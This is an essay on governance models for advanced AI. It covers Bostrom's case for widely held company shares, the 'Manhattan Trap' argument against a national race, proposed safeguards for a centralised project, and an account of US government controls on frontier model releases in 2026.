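Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that governments could set up an international project quickly, or protect its secrets if its staff came from all over the world. CERN does not have this secrecy problem because few people want to steal its results for military use. Intelsat is a more useful precedent for bargaining between states. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost some of its power, and the organization had a second chamber with one vote per country. Neither model would automatically prevent competition,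 and the Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite network, Intersputnik. Competition of this kind is a drawback for anyone who wants one careful project without a race, though it gives some protection against a monopoly.

### Whether shares measure influence

Bostrom prefers an arrangement fairly close to the present one, in which one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He expects powerful investors in many countries to press the government to keep that promise, since they would lose money if it didn't, and he thinks foreign rivals who own shares might race less hard against the companies.

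Bostrom supports this by comparing inequality in ownership. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction of the population shares something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership around the world scores about 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership would be slightly more equal with widely owned companies than with an American national project.

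Bostrom's figure for shares is a guess. He starts from the coefficient for global wealth, about 0.89, and adjusts it upwards because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. He also assumes that people would own the AI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general, though founders and early investors hold much of today's leading companies. His figure for a national project is also generous, as he says, because it assumes every American would have an equal say. Belfield's allies also do well by the same formula. A coalition with a tenth of the world's population would score 0.90 if its citizens had equal stakes, and the countries Belfield names have more than a tenth.

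Even an accurate coefficient for shares would be a poor measure of influence, because votes need not be proportional to profits. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry one vote, others ten and others 1,000. If one share in 100 carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's founders already hold a majority of the general vote, however many people buy the company's other shares.

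Ordinary shareholders also often leave voting to fund managers. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies, and compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians. But citizens choose their representatives directly and can vote them out, while most savers choose a fund for its fees and returns. A poor farmer who owns no shares would have no say in another country's national project or in a foreign company, so the more equal score mostly reflects the position of wealthier people outside America.

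Wider ownership would not necessarily make a company's work more visible, either. Bostrom notes that companies stay private partly to avoid disclosing sensitive information. He mentions that exemptions from American securities rules, or listings in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, could encourage them to sell shares more widely by letting them disclose less.

A stronger part of Bostrom's case is what he calls "a kind of dual veto", shared between the company and the government. The government could block a dangerous product, and the company could refuse to build what a president wanted. This protects people only while the two disagree, so it would not stop executives and officials who agreed to keep a model secret. A company can also start using a model internally before the government knows there is anything to block.

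The company's veto would be weaker under soft nationalisation, which means extensive government control without ownership. American defence contractors already work this way. Most are publicly traded, but the government is their main customer. It decides who gets security clearance, limits foreign investment, stations its own staff at their factories and can require them to fill its orders first. Bostrom thinks AI companies might have more trouble keeping their independence than weapons makers, because they would employ few people and the public might blame them for job losses. He also expects that fast progress would require closer contact with officials, perhaps with government representatives inside the company. These representatives could spot a dangerous plan early, but they might also come to see the company's success as their own.

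Bostrom suggests a device that would let outsiders stop the work. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the data centres, which would run only while at least four signals arrived. At least six countries would have to withhold their signals to stop the work. He proposes this mainly to protect foreign investors if the United States seized the company. It could also protect people from misuse, if the countries learned of the misuse in time and the host had not disabled the device.

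### The "Manhattan Trap"

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. The case for such a race depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about their survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they also count against racing.

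If advanced AI could defeat any foreign army, China or Russia would see an American project to build it as an existential threat and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Losing control of the AI would also be more dangerous for the United States, because it could presumably defeat the American army too. If the project succeeded, the people in charge of the AI would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments. The public would have no chance to object to a project that was rushed and kept secret.

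Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it could check that the other was doing so too. The same situation arises in the RAND model when the added danger is large. They expect checking to be feasible because a project to build superintelligence would be large and easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. This is the least convincing step, since the leading companies use the same chips to serve customers, train commercial models and automate their own research. A country that wanted to cheat could let a company do it. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Someone who instead expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has no reason to accept the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, but also has much less reason to start a Manhattan Project.

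In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom. Staff would report on the AI's abilities at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind it grew by a set amount, and whenever it showed an ability on an agreed list. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

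Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the process would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

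These measures would improve on the wartime bomb project, where scientists' objections were slow to reach decision-makers and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the next step. But the reports would go to the board, selected officials and the project's own risk teams. Congress would also need them to judge whether the board was doing its job.

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its safeguards once it was powerful enough. The employees' right to call a pause is a good safeguard while the project needs them, but it weakens as AI takes over their work. The requirement for board approval would be harder to ignore if the data centres could not start a training run without cryptographic keys from several board members, preferably including some whom the president could not dismiss.

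### The American arrangement of 2026

In 2026 the United States moved towards a mixed system without passing a law to create one. The government became a more important customer in May, when the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On June 5 the president told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. By then, the same agencies were helping to decide which models were too dangerous for other people to use.

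The president had signed an executive order on the subject three days earlier. R&D World reports that he had planned to sign a version in May that allowed 90 days to review each model, but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks warned him by phone that it would slow American companies down. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the final version, allows up to 30 days. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattacks and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". Companies can volunteer to let the government examine a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

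A company can ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the order doesn't require it to. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that intends to keep a model for its own staff has no deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. A model that was excellent at designing other AI or running political campaigns might not count as a covered model, because the test is for cyber abilities.

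On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. It said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic considered this a narrow problem and said it had not received detailed written reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.

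The government let Anthropic restore the models on July 1. If the danger was real, officials had shown they could act within days, which no state regulator or shareholder could have done. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary, because the government had not agreed any threshold with companies beforehand or run a formal test. It also says a report from Amazon, which develops its own models, apparently prompted the ban. The government had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked.

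On June 26, without waiting for a government order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The company said the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

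The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the requests are voluntary only in name, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that, without public rules, officials could favour their friends. They could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or approve one company's model while delaying a competitor's.

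An analysis in Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A voluntary system is harder to challenge because if a company agrees to delay a model for fear of an order, there may be no order for a judge to review. Members of the public who might have wanted the model released sooner, or not at all, have even less basis for a lawsuit.

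The government has also kept the rules themselves secret. It finished the framework for voluntary testing by the August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

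On October 30, 12 weeks after Protect Democracy's original request, four government offices refused to release another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the seven-page framework itself among them. The offices relied on exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using.

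Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests, companies could train models to pass them, and criminals could learn which weaknesses it was looking for. Neither reason justifies hiding the legal authority, the appeals procedure or the rules for choosing partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) makes the best case for the order. It argues that the order provides the framework for a workable system but should have been compulsory. A compulsory system would need a law, so Congress would have to debate the rules in public.

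On October 4 the president announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. A task force that brought the agencies together could give Congress one official to question about AI. But an intelligence chief can classify much of what the task force learns, and creating it does not by itself give legislators or the public a right to see anything.

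So far the arrangement has added some oversight but very little accountability. Officials can examine some models before release and have shown that they can take one off the market. Companies that once decided alone when to release a model now decide together with officials, and the public knows less about the officials' rules than about the companies' own safety policies. Much of what the public knows about the summer's restrictions came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to explain why customers could not use their products. They would have no such reason if the government asked them to keep quiet about a model nobody was expecting.

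The arrangement may even make withholding models more attractive. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales because it had released its models. If it had kept them for its American staff, the ban would have cost it almost nothing. Companies that want to avoid officials' attention now have another reason to delay a release. Companies can also seek officials' support by offering them early access while everyone else waits.

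The president has also said his team would "look into" giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. This could spread the profits more widely, but it would not let the public see or stop what the companies do unless the stake came with voting rights and access to information. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, let companies challenge the restriction in court and perhaps give itself the power to overrule it. Those rules would make officials answer for the restrictions they impose, but they would not reveal a model that a company withholds on its own or quietly shares with the government.
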